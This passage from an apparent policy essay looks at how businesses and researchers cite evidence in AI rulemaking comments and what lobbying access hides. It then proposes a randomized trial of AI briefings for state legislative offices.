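A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies and civil society groups had more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is why the study found little sign of information capture in the comments.

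Much of the literature was new. Preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 42% of the citations to research, and businesses cited them at about the same rate as other groups. Only 43.5% of the preprints had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Regulators who want current evidence on AI often have to judge research that has not been peer reviewed.

Gaps in the study make its finding on capture less reassuring. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and keep its own comment brief. The researchers also counted a company's technical report as a website if the company had published it as one, and they removed reports that commenters attached as supplements. The evidence that businesses cite less of the formal literature is therefore stronger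 than the evidence that they supply less technical information.

Comparing comments of equal length also does not address Wendy Wagner's concern about volume. A company's 60-page comment may strain an agency's staff even if it cites fewer sources per page than a university's comment does.

Private meetings are a larger gap in the evidence. An executive can show an official unpublished test results that neither the official nor their staff can check. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A company that regularly meets officials in private has less need to cite sources in its public comments, so it could have strong private influence even though those comments cite few sources.

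California is an example of how officials come to depend on such access. One participant interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, recalled that the legislature had cut its research staff during a budget crisis and that the subject experts "were the lobbyists now". This does not prove that AI companies have captured any agency. To test that, researchers would need to compare changes in the text of a rule with records of who met whom and what each company asked for.

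### From tax letters to frontier AI

The evidence in the Brazilian trial was unusually easy to act on. Several earlier experiments had found that reminder letters worked, and sending them was cheap and uncontroversial, so a mayor who believed the evidence knew what to do. By contrast, an official who learns that a new model can complete longer cyberattacks still has to choose among testing rules, export controls, better network security and doing nothing, and experts disagree about which would help.

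This also makes success harder to define. Hjort and colleagues could count adoptions because they had good reason to think adoption was an improvement. If a briefing on frontier AI leads ten more legislators to introduce bills, those bills could be wise, useless or harmful, and counting them as successes would reward a briefer who alarmed people.

Facts about frontier AI also change faster. Reminder letters presumably still worked much the same way when the interviewers called, 15 to 24 months after the session, so a mayor who remembered the lecture was still well informed. Over the same period, at the rates AISI has measured, the length of cyber task an AI system can complete would grow almost fourfold at the low end, and perhaps more than thirtyfold. A legislator who perfectly remembered a 2024 lecture on AI agents might therefore be confidently wrong two years later.

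Brazilian officials trusted large studies more than small ones. This is sensible, but much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from a few tests of a single model, sometimes in a version the public cannot use. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, notes that academic research usually takes years, while policymakers may have only weeks or months to act. An official who waits for a large study of a frontier model will probably get it after companies have replaced that model.

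The results might also be different today because of politics. In 2021, the ethical and economic messages about AI worked equally well on legislators from both parties. Later events raised doubts about whether AI policy would stay bipartisan, so Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and examined debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois for *How new issues become polarized*. An email that both parties welcomed in 2021 might now seem partisan.

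The effects could also be larger with AI, because many legislators know much less about frontier AI than mayors know about collecting taxes. In Brazil, about a third of the control towns already used reminder letters, which left less room for the briefing to help. States without AI laws responded more, which fits this idea, though the reason could also be that they had heard less from think tanks.

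### A feasible trial of AI briefings

A university or foundation could find out which of these effects is stronger by testing an AI briefing program, at fairly low cost. The main obstacle is that there are too few offices. Suppose a third of offices would answer a factual question about AI correctly without help, and a briefing raised that share by ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a simple trial would need about 360 offices in each group, or 720 in all, but Congress has only 535 voting members. If only 38% of the invited offices attended, as in Brazil, the trial would need about 2,500 in each group.

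An earlier experiment in an unnamed Southern state suggests a way around this problem. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether research on pending proposals affected legislators' support for them. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer explained that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, each of whom heard about four bills chosen at random. He could then compare each legislator's positions on those bills with their positions on the rest.

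Researchers could run an AI version with 120 state legislative offices that agreed beforehand to take part. They would prepare briefings on 12 topics, such as incident reporting, open-weight models, tests of dangerous capabilities and companies' internal use of AI. Each office would receive four, chosen at random. This would produce 480 cases in which an office had a briefing on a topic and 960 in which it did not. If the cases were independent, the trial could detect a difference of about eight points. They would not be fully independent, because each office supplies 12, but comparing the topics on which an office was briefed with those on which it was not removes much of that problem. Every office would get something useful, which should make recruiting easier.

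The briefers should have no financial ties to AI companies and should work from the same dated fact sheets. Half of the briefings, also chosen at random, would come with a one-page monthly update. Comparing the two halves would show whether continuing contact is worth the extra work. *Troubling translation* argued that it is but could not test the claim.

Staff would answer short questions on all 12 topics after one month and again after six. A panel of experts with opposing views on regulation would agree on the correct answers in advance and revise them as the technology changed. Some questions should cover facts that had changed since the briefing. If offices that received a single briefing did worse on these questions than offices that received none, the program would have left their staff with outdated beliefs.

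The researchers would also collect bills, amendments and questions at hearings. Experts who did not know which briefings each office had received would judge whether each text described the technology correctly and whether it would do what its sponsor intended. They would not score whether it made regulation stricter or looser. These results should be secondary, because few offices write an AI bill in any six-month period. Some of this tracking may already exist, because the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) planned to follow all state AI legislation and the evidence behind it, and to send policy briefs to legislators with scientific training.

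Legislators talk to one another, which could distort the comparison. If a briefed member explained incident reporting to a colleague in the control group for that topic, the colleague would also improve, and the program would look less effective than it was. The researchers could limit this by recruiting only a few offices from each state, and they could ask staff where they had learned each answer.

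Stanford could start smaller, with a lottery for places at its boot camp. But with 24 people attending and 24 unsuccessful applicants, a single year's trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. Stanford would need to combine several years' results and keep its questions up to date throughout.
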